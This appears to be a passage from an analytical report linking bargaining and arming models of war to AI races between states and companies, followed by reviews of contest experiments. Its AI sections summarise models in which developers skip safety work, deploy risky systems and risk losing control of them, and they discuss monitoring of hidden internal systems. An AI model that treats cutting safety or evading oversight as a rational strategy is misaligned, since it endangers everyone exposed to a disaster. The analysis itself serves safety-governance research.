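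### War because power is shifting

In these models, power shifts because states choose to arm. But the balance of power can also shift for other reasons, such as one state's faster economic growth. Powell worked out how large and how rapid the shift must be to cause a war.

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stream, but each side bears a war cost of 0.1 per period. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war today. War now is worth (0.60 − 0.10) × 10 = 5.0 to A and (0.40 − 0.10) × 10 = 3.0 to B.

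A knows that its chance of winning will fall to 50% in the next period and stay there. To prevent a war, B can give A everything today, which is worth 1. If B sets the terms once it is stronger and gives A only as much as A could get by fighting then, A's future is worth (0.50 − 0.10) × 10 = 4.0, or 3.6 discounted to today. The best deal is therefore worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, which is less than A expects from fighting now, so A fights. If A's chance fell only to 56%, the best deal would be worth 5.14, and A would accept it.

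Powell's own condition is more favourable to peace. It depends on how much B could promise A without giving itself a reason to fight later. In the next period, B could get 4.0 by fighting, so it could credibly leave A the other 6.0. A deal today could then be worth as much as 6.4 to A, and A goes to war only if its chance of winning falls below about 34%. When B dictates the terms, the threshold is 54%. The difference comes entirely from who has the bargaining power after the shift. An observer who knew the exact balance of forces but not who would have that power could still misjudge the danger of war.

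Powell's general condition for war is

0.9 × (B's war payoff next period) − (B's war payoff now) > (value of the whole stream) − (both sides' war payoffs now)

where 0.9 is the discount factor. The left side measures how much B gains from the shift in power. The right side is what the states save by not fighting, which is 10 − 8 = 2 in this example. If A's chance falls from 60% to 30% in one period, B's next war payoff is 6.0, so the left side is 5.4 − 3.0 = 2.4 and war follows. If the same fall takes two periods, with a stop at 45%, the left side is 1.05 in the first period and 0.9 in the second, and the condition for war does not hold in either. A slow decline gives B time to compensate A at each stage.

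The same reasoning applies to first-strike advantages and disputes over strategic territory. A state that does not strike first may immediately lose the advantage to its rival, which amounts to a very rapid power shift. Conceding strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, strengthens the state that receives it and leads to further demands.

Bahar Leventoğlu and Branislav Slantchev, in *The Armed Peace* (2007), criticised such accounts for explaining how wars start but not how fighting solves the commitment problem. The question doesn't arise in the worked example because it assumes that one side wins everything. But many wars end in a settlement between two surviving states, and the loser may then have the same reasons as before to distrust the winner's promises.

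### Matching instead of attacking

Under Powell's condition, a declining state has two choices, a deal or a war. It might also try matching its rival's build-up so that the balance of power does not change. The following illustration, which is not Powell's, extends his example.

Suppose A can keep its 60% chance of winning by spending *s* every period, and that the two states divide the stream 60 to 40 as long as it does. Matching is worth (0.60 − *s*) × 10 to A, and war is still worth (0.60 − 0.10) × 10, so A prefers matching whenever *s* is less than 0.1, the per-period cost of war. If *s* is 0.05, matching is worth 5.5, compared with 5.0 for war and 4.6 for the deal A would otherwise have refused. If *s* is 0.15, matching is worth 4.5, and A would rather fight.

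If the spending is temporary, A should compare the total costs of arming and war. Matching at 0.15 per period for five periods costs about 0.6 after discounting, while war costs 1.0. An intense race can therefore be preferable to war if both sides expect it to end, and a mild race may not be if it never ends.

A can match B's weapons only if it has the resources to keep up. If B is gaining power through a larger population or faster growth, A can prevent the shift only by spending an increasing share of its income on weapons. Matching may also discourage B from building at all, since B gains nothing from weapons that A is certain to offset. If both states keep building anyway, they must doubt each other's willingness to respond, fear falling behind if they stop, or want the weapons for some other reason.

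### Fighting to be rid of the cost of arms

The cost of arms can also lead to war when power is not shifting. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this cause of war "costly peace" and argues that bargaining cannot succeed if peace leaves the two sides with less in total than they expect to have after a war.

The example above shows why. A has a 60% chance of winning, B has a 40% chance, and war costs each of them 0.1, so A expects 0.5 per period from fighting and B expects 0.3, a total of 0.8. If each state must spend 0.05 per period on arms to keep the peace, they have 0.9 left to divide, and many divisions give both more than war would. If each must spend 0.15, they have only 0.7 left, and no division gives both as much as they expect from war. This is true even though neither state has misjudged the other or expects to grow weaker. Both could do better by disarming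 than by fighting, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed.

Coe counts any cost of peace that would continue after a war as a cost of the war. If the victor still had to garrison a hostile country or arm against a third state, the 0.8 in the example would be smaller and war less attractive. In his account, peace can also be costly for reasons other than arming. Outsiders may impose sanctions that end only if one side is overthrown, and when one state takes tribute from another, it discourages production and leaves less for both. He attributes the 2003 Iraq War to the arming problem, specifically the cost to the United States of maintaining the balance of power with Iraq.

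The economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas reached a similar conclusion by a different route in 2000. They showed that rivals who could settle each dispute peacefully might still fight, because the winner would have less need to arm in future. In the contest from the start of this report, two states each spend 0.2 on arms to divide a prize of 0.8. Suppose the prize is available again in every period and the states have failed to agree on any limit on arms. Once it has paid for its current arms, each state can settle for 0.4 now and 0.2 in each later period, net of arms spending. Or it can fight for an even chance of winning the whole prize in every period from now on, with no further spending on arms. With a discount factor of 0.9, settling is worth 2.2 and fighting is worth 4.0 less whatever the war destroys. The states therefore prefer war unless it would permanently destroy at least 45% of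 the prize.

If the discount factor were 0.5, a war that destroyed 25% would be enough to deter the states. So patience makes war more attractive here, because a patient state puts more value on ending the contest for good. In the earlier example of repeated disarmament, patience helped states keep their promises.

Trade can offset this incentive, because war also ends trade between the rivals. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, study two countries that arm, then either fight over a disputed resource or divide it and trade. If war is destructive enough, peace is stable whatever the gains from trade. When war is less destructive, large enough gains from trade can keep the peace, sometimes with no arms at all. But if the countries produce similar goods and so gain little from trade, peace is stable only when their resources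 are unequal enough. Evenly matched countries compete harder and spend more on arms, so each has more to save by eliminating the other.

Arming costs can favour war in another way. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) finds, in a one-period model, that a richer country may prefer to commit itself to war before either side arms. War in the model does extra damage to the output that the winner takes from the loser, so the poorer country can hope to seize less and arms less than it would before a negotiation. This result requires that a country can commit itself to war but not to lower arms, which the paper acknowledges might not be possible.

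An unarmed peace has a related weakness. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) presents a one-period model in which a country that expects its rival to be unarmed may gain by building weapons and declaring war. The poorer country has more to gain because it can seize a richer rival's output. In this model, peace is never stable if war destroys nothing. Stable peace becomes possible when war is destructive enough, more of each country's output is safe from seizure, and resources are fairly equal.

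The two papers reach opposite conclusions about equality because they consider different kinds of peace. Equal resources favor peace when the countries do not have to arm to keep it, since neither has much to take from the other. When they are arming to bargain, equality makes the contest more expensive and increases the reward for ending it.

### Build-ups that the threat of attack prevents

A rising state often has some control over how fast it rises. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme, which a government can decide not to make. If its rival can see the investment and would attack before it was complete, the government has good reason not to begin. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance,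 is a short introduction to the paper and to the power-shift problem.

In the earlier case, A's chance of winning fell from 60% to 50%. Now suppose that it falls only if B invests in new weapons. Without them, the states divide the stream 60 to 40, and B's share is worth 4.0. If B invests openly, A attacks, because war is worth 5.0 to A and the best available deal is worth only 4.6. War would leave B with 3.0, so B does not invest. The threat of war prevents the power shift, and an observer would see neither an arms race nor a war.

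If B can build in secret, it may finish the weapon before A finds out. B would then get 0.4 now and 0.6 in every later period, worth 5.8 in total before subtracting the cost of the weapon. Building in secret is worth the risk for B if the chance that A discovers the programme and attacks is less than about 64%. A knows this, and may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro conclude that states may rationally start preventive wars against rivals that turn out not to be arming. They also find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to be against such rivals, because a state that expects an effective attack has more reason not to arm.

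Their argument attributes much preventive war to poor information, which Powell's condition does not require. It applies best to weapons programmes that a rival could destroy in time, and less well to power shifts caused by economic growth, which a government is unlikely to give up. A's threat to attack must also be believable. If A could match B's weapons for less than the cost of a war, B would expect A to match them rather than attack. When a state arms openly and its rival does not threaten force, this suggests that the rival does not expect a decisive shift, prefers to match the weapons, or has no attack that would work.

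### Why a moderate advantage for the attacker is worst

In Fearon's 2011 draft, a greater advantage for the attacker makes peace more expensive until the states prefer war. Beyond that point, a greater advantage doesn't change their welfare, because he assumes that war costs the same whatever weapons they have. Bressler and colleagues drop that assumption and find that welfare rises again as the advantage grows further, so they call welfare U-shaped in offensive advantage.

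Part of the upturn comes from lower spending. Extra arms matter most when attackers and defenders are evenly matched. In the 2018 example, an attacker's chance of winning with equal forces is *m*/(*m* + 1). When *m* is 1, a 1% increase in the attacker's arms raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. When *m* is 9, the same increase adds only 0.09 points, because the attacker already wins 90% of the time.

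The wars are also shorter. Bressler and colleagues model a war as a series of operations, each of which may end the war or leave a stalemate, and a large advantage for the attacker makes an early end more likely. They point to Japan, where warlords fought from about 1467 to 1600 because none could hold much territory, until three successive leaders used new military organisation and technology to unify the country. In China, the state of Qin ended more than two centuries of warfare in a nine-year campaign, helped by better siege methods.

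These cases fit the model, but they also show how much it depends on conquest bringing lasting peace. Japan and China became single states whose new rulers could keep order. Where a victor has other rivals or cannot control what it has taken, the costs of anarchy continue. Bressler and colleagues regard a voluntary federation as better than conquest because it removes the need to arm and avoids a war.

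### Signs that separate the two models

The models share the same commitment problem, and both can produce peace. Peace alone does not show which one applies, since the threat of attack can prevent a build-up as well as a war. A better test is what rivals do when one of them starts to pull ahead. If arming is the main cost, the other should build more weapons in response, and the stocks should eventually level off. If the main danger is bargaining failure, in which rivals fight although some division would have left both better off, the state that expects to fall behind should attack before its rival gains the advantage.

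Some of these signs can have other causes. A build-up may level off because money runs out, and a leader may propose limits to preserve its lead. A race can also begin with matching and come to fit the other model if one side can no longer keep up, as with the lead of five units to three. The signs are therefore more useful together than alone, and the timing of each response matters as much as its size.

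| Sign | If costly arming is the better model | If bargaining failure is the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a rival's build-up | Matching, as long as it costs less than war | Attack, sabotage or an ultimatum while the rival is still weak enough |
| Response to the rival's stock | Building depends on the weapons the rival has or could soon add, and slows once a breakout would fail | Action depends on the rival's expected future strength and may come before the weapons exist |
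| Levelling off | Stocks settle at a stable level until technology or aims change | No stable level; the rivalry ends in war, coercion or a deal that compensates the declining side |
| Interest in limits | Both sides want limits or monitoring that make the balance cheaper to keep | The declining side wants to freeze the balance now, and talks fail because the rising side cannot guarantee its later conduct |
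| Threats of force | Threats do not grow much with small leads, because the other side catches up | Threats grow with the expected lead and are strongest just before it becomes secure |

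## Theory: formal models of AI races and what they share with arming

The signs that distinguish costly arming from bargaining failure come from models of states with armies. Applying them to AI requires deciding what corresponds to an army, a breakout and an attack, and the answers differ between states and companies. The main formal models of AI races also omit some parts of the arming model and add a danger it lacks, an accident that harms every competitor.

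### Translating the arming model

| In the arming model | Between states | Between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Computing power, staff and energy bought for the sake of the lead; safety work skipped to keep it | The same, beyond what customers would justify |
| Butter | Consumption, and investment in anything else, including civilian AI | Profit, and other products |
| Disputed issues | Territory, trade terms, technical standards, influence over other countries | Customers, investors and staff |
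| Contest success function | How a lead in AI changes each side's bargaining power | How a lead changes each company's share of the market |
| Breakout | A sudden or secret push to a system that gives a decisive advantage before the rival can respond | A hidden lead in internal systems, which wins customers but cannot destroy the rival |
| Attack | Sabotage of data centres, a military strike, or coercion using AI | None; the nearest equivalents are a takeover or driving the rival out of business |
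| Gain from conquest | Control over the rival | The customers of a rival that fails |
| Enforcement | No authority above the states | Courts and regulators, for companies under the same government |

Arms are the hardest entry to define because a data centre, unlike a tank, can train a military system one month and serve customers the next. Spending counts as arming only if the state or company would not have chosen it without a rival. Skipped safety work belongs in the same row because it also speeds up development, though it saves money and raises the chance of an accident.

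For states, the whole model carries over, including the war constraint, since a decisive lead in AI could threaten a rival's survival. But nobody knows how much offensive advantage advanced AI would give.

Companies cannot conquer one another, so only the contest part of the arming model applies to them. This should make restraint easier in one respect, because companies have no equivalent of the war constraint, below which states cannot safely agree to go. If the threat of renewed competition can hold companies to a limit at all, it could in principle hold them to what each would spend without a rival. A government could also enforce a limit on the companies it regulates. But competition law may forbid rivals to agree on one privately, and a government may be reluctant to restrain its own companies while another government lets its companies race. Companies can also affect the danger of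 war, since a state may see a foreign company's data centres as part of its rival's strength.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. In the model, the first team to build a true AI wins an enormous prize and the race ends. These assumptions fit poorly with the present competition, in which companies release one system after another and earn money from each, but later formal models still build on the paper.

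Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

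Suppose two teams choose the same safety level *s*, and neither knows anything about its own capability or the other's. One team then considers cutting its safety by a small amount, *ε*.

1. Its chance of winning rises from one half by *ε*/*µ*.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the extra chance is worth *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*.
3. Half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs *ε*/2.

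The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), or stays at full safety if this is above 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, each team chooses 0.5. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both were fully safe, but half of all races now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.50. As with the two states that each spent 0.2 on arms, neither team gains an advantage, but the teams' loss comes from risk instead of spending.

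The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, worked out from their formulas for different levels of information.

| Weight of skill, *µ* | Enmity, *e* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

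Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' capabilities increases the danger. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble on lower safety, and a leader that learns its rival is close can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. With *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams with no such information take full precautions, but five cut safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

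In this model, the teams share a risk of disaster, but they choose only once, so nothing accumulates, and they have no option to attack. The model also leaves out the trade-off between arms and consumption, because teams give up only safety to go faster.

### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing over many periods for a decisive strategic advantage. Their knowledge of a technology grows by chance through three levels, and at the top level the technology is perfectly safe. At lower levels, each state chooses in every period whether to wait or deploy. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and both states receive −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is always below 1, so each state would rather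 lose than share a disaster.

Suppose two states are level at the middle stage. If both wait until one masters the technology, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth −*e*/2. A cautious version deployed now has a 45% chance of winning, a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of changing nothing. If *e* is 0.6, waiting is worth −0.30 and deploying is worth −0.05 − 0.5 × 0.30, or −0.20, so a state deploys. If *e* is 0.15, waiting is worth −0.075 and deploying −0.0875, so both can wait. In this example, the shared risk is enough to keep both states from deploying early when enmity is below 0.2.

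A laggard in the race does not cut corners if it would still have little chance of winning, or if it can tolerate losing. If enmity is high and its older technology still has a fair chance of success, it does cut corners, and the leader may also take more risks to end the race first. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can compete with a version of the technology it understands better.

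Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous, an effect they call risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and a state risks causing a disaster each time it deploys its most powerful version of the technology. If that risk is below about 17%, both states deploy the powerful version at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back until it catches up. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and if the two draw level they use only the cautious version. A research breakthrough that cut the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster.

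In this model, knowledge accumulates at no cost to the states, both share the risk of disaster, and neither can attack the other to stop its research. Stafford and colleagues also considered the case where progress is costly. A state might then deploy a dangerous system to escape the cost of competing, much as costly peace leads to war in Coe's account. They expected this to be rare, because states cannot easily turn most of their resources to research, and they knew of no clear historical case. They wrote in 2022, before most of the recent growth in spending on compute.

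Knowledge can also be traded. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

### When companies can pace each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a pause to a full race, and its capability accumulates. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed below the companies' maximum. When the more capable company moves past the threshold, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. Development costs nothing, and each company's profit rises with its own progress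 and falls with its rival's.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a company's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, a company that chooses safety moves at half of full speed, and companies discount the future at a rate of 3. For simplicity, the disaster rate here is the same at any distance above the threshold.

If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5, so racing is worth the risk when the disaster rate is below 0.5. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, 0.5 × 2, or 1.0. When the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1.0, either racing or pacing can last. Both companies prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects its rival to. Above 1.0, a company that is ahead gains by pausing at the threshold even if its rival always races,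 so racing by both is no longer stable.

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which can last | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.40 | Either | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Either | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing | Any |

The last column adds a delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the system. One unit of time is how long a company at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. A company that cheats on pacing hides its extra progress for the length of the lag and has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds. This is the commercial counterpart of a breakout, although the cheating company gains only higher profits. Outside evaluators who monitor internal systems would shorten the lag, much as inspectors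 make arsenals smaller in Fearon's 2011 draft.

The shared risk restrains the companies only while they are near the threshold. If safety is far behind, pausing would leave them exposed for a long time and make them forgo growth, so the leader keeps racing. With a lag, Fudenberg and Koh find that it is an equilibrium for both companies to race, however large the risk. If the companies start tied, one that slows down alone does not reduce the danger, because its rival's system then determines the danger.

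In this model, capability accumulates and both companies share the risk of disaster, but neither can attack the other. Their payoffs include only profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

A common argument for racing treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes it as the belief that if we do not build it, they will, which would be worse. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this belief with a model in which two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing.

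Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner has raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which inflicts a loss of *C* on each state. A state improves its chance of winning by racing while the other pauses. The table gives the results for evenly matched states when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and when a small advantage usually decides the race.

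| Cost of losing control, *C* | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

The row for *C* = 1 shows a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 3, a state wants to pause if its rival does, so the problem is trust. At *C* = 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The game changes at *C* values of about 1.6 and 8.9. Reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier.

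Inequality between states can undermine a pause. If one state has an 88% chance of winning an even contest and *C* is 3, it will pause whatever its rival does. The weaker state will still race, because racing raises its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.15. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". It resembles the case of the frustrated laggard, except that the weaker state's gamble does not depend on a good chance of success.

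Their claim that a pause may be closer than people assume depends on how much national leaders fear losing control. They cite polls, open letters and the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which are evidence of concern but cannot show that any government considers losing control several times as bad as winning would be good. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The model includes a shared risk of disaster but no accumulation and no option to attack.

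### Compute that earns revenue

None of these models subtracts spending on compute from the payoffs, whereas in the arming model spending is the only loss. Neither approach fits AI well, because compute is expensive but also earns revenue. The contest from the start of this report can show what difference revenue makes.

In that contest, each rival spent 0.2 to compete for a prize of 0.8 and recovered none of that spending. Suppose instead that every unit spent on compute earns back half a unit from customers. Each unit of compute now has half the net cost, so each rival spends 0.4 and recovers 0.2. Its net cost is still 0.2, and the two still waste half the prize, although they spend twice as much on compute.

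The result changes if the first units of compute earn more than they cost and later ones earn less. Suppose *G* units of compute earn revenue of √*G*. A company without a rival would build 0.25 units and make a profit of 0.25 on them. With a rival and the same prize of 0.8, it builds 0.58 units. Its spending more than doubles, but its profit on the compute falls by only 0.07, to 0.18. Measuring the cost of anarchy therefore requires knowing what the additional compute earns, as well as total spending on compute.

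Revenue matters more for states that arm to deter an attack. In the example from Fearon's 2018 model where *m* was 0.4, peace required each state to spend 0.40. If half of that spending paid for itself, peace would be worth more to both states, and each would need to spend only 0.22, at a net cost of 0.11. Peace would remain possible until *m* reached about 0.82, twice the earlier limit. Compute that earns revenue thus weakens the pressure to fight to escape the cost of arms. However, data centres that a government can quickly turn from civilian to military work may make a breakout easier, which raises *m*.

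### Risks that fall on every competitor

Cutting safety differs from arming in who bears the losses. A state pays for its own weapons, which hurt its rival only by worsening the rival's bargain or increasing the threat it faces. An AI accident could harm a cautious competitor as much as a reckless one, as well as people who were never part of the race.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a more gradual version in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). The cost of automating work falls as compute grows, but people can check only a limited amount of the output. If AI agents do 100 units of work and people can verify 30, only those 30 add to useful production, and the rest builds up as waste and hidden risk. A company that deploys unverified agents keeps the gains and spreads the risk across the economy, so deployment can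 become a prisoner's dilemma among companies.

| Model | Rivals | Accumulation | Option to attack | Shared disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon (2018) | States | No | Yes | No |
| Fearon (2011) | States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams | No | No | Yes |
| Stafford and colleagues | States | Yes, of knowledge | No | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Companies | Yes, of capability | No | Yes |
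| Roussel and colleagues | States | No | No | Yes |
| Catalini and colleagues | Companies | Yes, of unverified work | No | Yes, as gradual harm |

A shared risk gives rivals a reason for restraint that arms do not, because even the winner may suffer the disaster. But the risk restrains a competitor only if slowing down lowers the chance of disaster enough to outweigh what the competitor gives up. Imagine five companies that each add four percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each would lose 20. Racing earns each company 1, while dropping out would reduce its expected loss by only 0.8. All five therefore race, and each gains 1 but has an expected loss of 4.

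Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the companies if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, that companies do this because a catastrophe would hit them even if they stayed out, so they may as well take part and hope to win. According to the school's article, a company that credibly commits to more safety should lead its rivals to slow down.

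The models therefore differ more on whether one competitor can reduce the shared risk than on whether that risk matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-company model, a leader near the safety threshold can temporarily remove the risk by pausing, and a high enough risk rules out universal racing. With many companies, each controls too little of the risk. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the size of the disaster determines the outcome, and they expect a pause to be harder with more states.

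Armstrong and colleagues find that rivals are safest when they know least, while Fudenberg and Koh find that transparency helps rivals cooperate. The findings differ because Armstrong and colleagues model a single race, in which learning that a rival is close makes a team cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh model a continuing relationship, in which transparency lets each company see that the other has kept to the agreed pace. Transparency without any agreement could thus increase the danger.

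### If rivals could also attack

Because these race models have no option to attack, they cannot show whether rivals would race or fight. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) comes closer to doing so. In its opening game between the United States and China, cooperation would produce the most growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

Adding a shared risk to Fearon's model would make war more tempting in one respect. Suppose an armed peace is worth 1.20 a year to two states, which value each year at 99% of the one before. Their peace is worth 120 in total. If racing also carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster that destroys everything, the peace is worth only about 60. A state that could end the race by force would recover much of the difference if it then developed AI more slowly itself. If it kept the same pace, for example to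 race a third state, the risk would remain.

A state might then attack a rival because it feared the rival's carelessness, even without expecting the rival to overtake it. To outsiders, this would look much like a preventive war over a shift in power, but the state could not have prevented it by matching the rival's progress, because the chance of an accident would have stayed as high or risen.

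## Laboratory experiments on arming and broken promises

The models so far assume that rivals choose their best response to each other. Economists and political scientists have tested this by paying people to play simplified versions of the same games. Some experiments measure how much players spend on arms, and others test whether players reject a peaceful settlement when nothing binds their rival to honour it later.

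### Producing or arming

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested a guns-versus-butter model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Such models predict that when the two sides fight over everything they produce, the poorer side often gains ground on the richer one, a result called the "paradox of power". *The Paradox of Power* (2008), a chapter by the same economists, explains that the poorer side has good reason to put relatively more into the conflict.

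Suppose that one side has a budget of 1.2 and the other has 0.8, and that each side's share of the joint income equals its share of the arms. Each does best to spend 0.5 on arms, which is 42% of the richer side's budget and 63% of the poorer side's. The richer side then produces 0.7 and the poorer side 0.3, and each takes half of the total, or 0.5. The richer side ends up with more income here only if the exponent in the contest formula is above 4, because the poorer side's budget is then too small to match the richer side's spending.

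Durham and colleagues found support for the paradox. The poorer side here arms more heavily for its size to take a larger share, whereas Fearon's smaller state did so to deter an attack.

### How much players overspend

Most contest experiments leave out production and have players spend money to win a prize. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies in which a player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. In the first, from 1989, pairs of players competed for $8. In equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing only their own spending, each player would spend $2, a quarter of the prize, as in the contest at the start of this report. On average, players spent significantly more.

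Of the 30 studies, 28 found significant overspending. The median excess over the equilibrium was 72%, and the excess ranged from 10% to 256% among those 28 studies. In several studies, the average player lost money.

If the two states in the earlier contest overspent by 72%, each would spend 0.34 instead of 0.20, and together they would use up 86% of the prize instead of half. But 72% is probably too high for two rivals. Sheremeta estimates that players overspend by about 22% when there are two of them, their budgets equal the prize, and they meet a new opponent each time. At that rate, the states would use up 61% of the prize.

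Players overspend more, relative to the equilibrium prediction, as their number grows. In one experiment, the excess was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Those rates imply that two players together spent about 65% of the prize's value, four spent about 120%, and nine spent nearly three times its value. A race among several AI developers could therefore waste much more than a model of two rivals implies.

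The models are better at predicting what makes spending rise or fall than how much players spend. In a later survey, *Experimental Research on Contests*, Sheremeta (2018) reports that most predictions about these changes hold, even though players still spend too much.

### Overspending that better promises would not cure

The inability to commit explains why players in a contest spend the equilibrium amount, but not why they spend more. One explanation is that they make mistakes. In an experiment with four players and a prize of 120, equilibrium spending was 22.5 each. Players with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and players with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. Players who chose at random would have averaged 30 and 20. A smaller budget leaves less room for large mistakes, though Sheremeta cautions that people may also spend more freely when they have more money.

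Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. At the end of a different experiment, players could spend real money to win a prize worth nothing, and more than 40% of them did. Those who spent more on the worthless prize had also tended to spend more on the real one.

Exaggerated fear of a rival can explain extra arms for deterrence, but not the excess spending to win a share of a prize. In the contest from the start of this report, a state that expected its rival to spend 0.3 instead of 0.2 would do best to spend 0.19, and a state that expected 0.1 would do best to spend 0.18.

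These results suggest that real races could cost more than the models predict, and that an inability to commit may not cause the whole loss. An enforced limit on spending could recover the excess as well as the cost of anarchy. A more trustworthy rival would not help much if leaders simply want to be first or misjudge what a lead is worth. When developers spend more than a model predicts, the excess is therefore weak evidence of a commitment problem.

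It is unclear how far these laboratory findings apply to governments and large companies, which have advisers and more time to correct mistakes, but also large budgets and leaders who may value winning more than students do. Even in the laboratory, people do not always overspend. Sheremeta notes that in experiments resembling competition for a promotion, average effort is close to what theory predicts.

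### Fighting to avoid future arming

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested whether people will fight to escape the cost of an armed peace. They recruited 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who earned about $30 each. In every match, two students competed for 100 points per round, and each paid a fixed fee of 30 points for arms. They could fight or split the points evenly, which left each with 20 after the fee. A fight destroyed 30 points in that round, and the computer picked the winner at random. The winner then received all 100 points in every later round without paying the fee again, and the loser received nothing.

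The chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Each student chose only once per match, and one player's decision to fight was enough to start a fight.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

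Fighting pays better than settling once the chance of another round is above one third. McBride and Skaperdas took the three probabilities from an earlier experiment in which a greater chance of meeting again made people cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma. The effect probably differs because a loser who has left the game cannot punish anyone.

The students responded to the future only roughly as the model predicts. More than a quarter chose to fight when there was no future to gain, and about a third chose to settle when fighting was worth nearly twice as much as settling. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students may have wanted to avoid risk.

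The arming fee makes fighting worthwhile in this game. Without it, at the highest chance of continuing, settling would be worth 200 points and fighting 185. But the fee was 30 in every match, so the experiment cannot show that the students fought to escape it. They may instead have been drawn to the idea of owning the whole prize.

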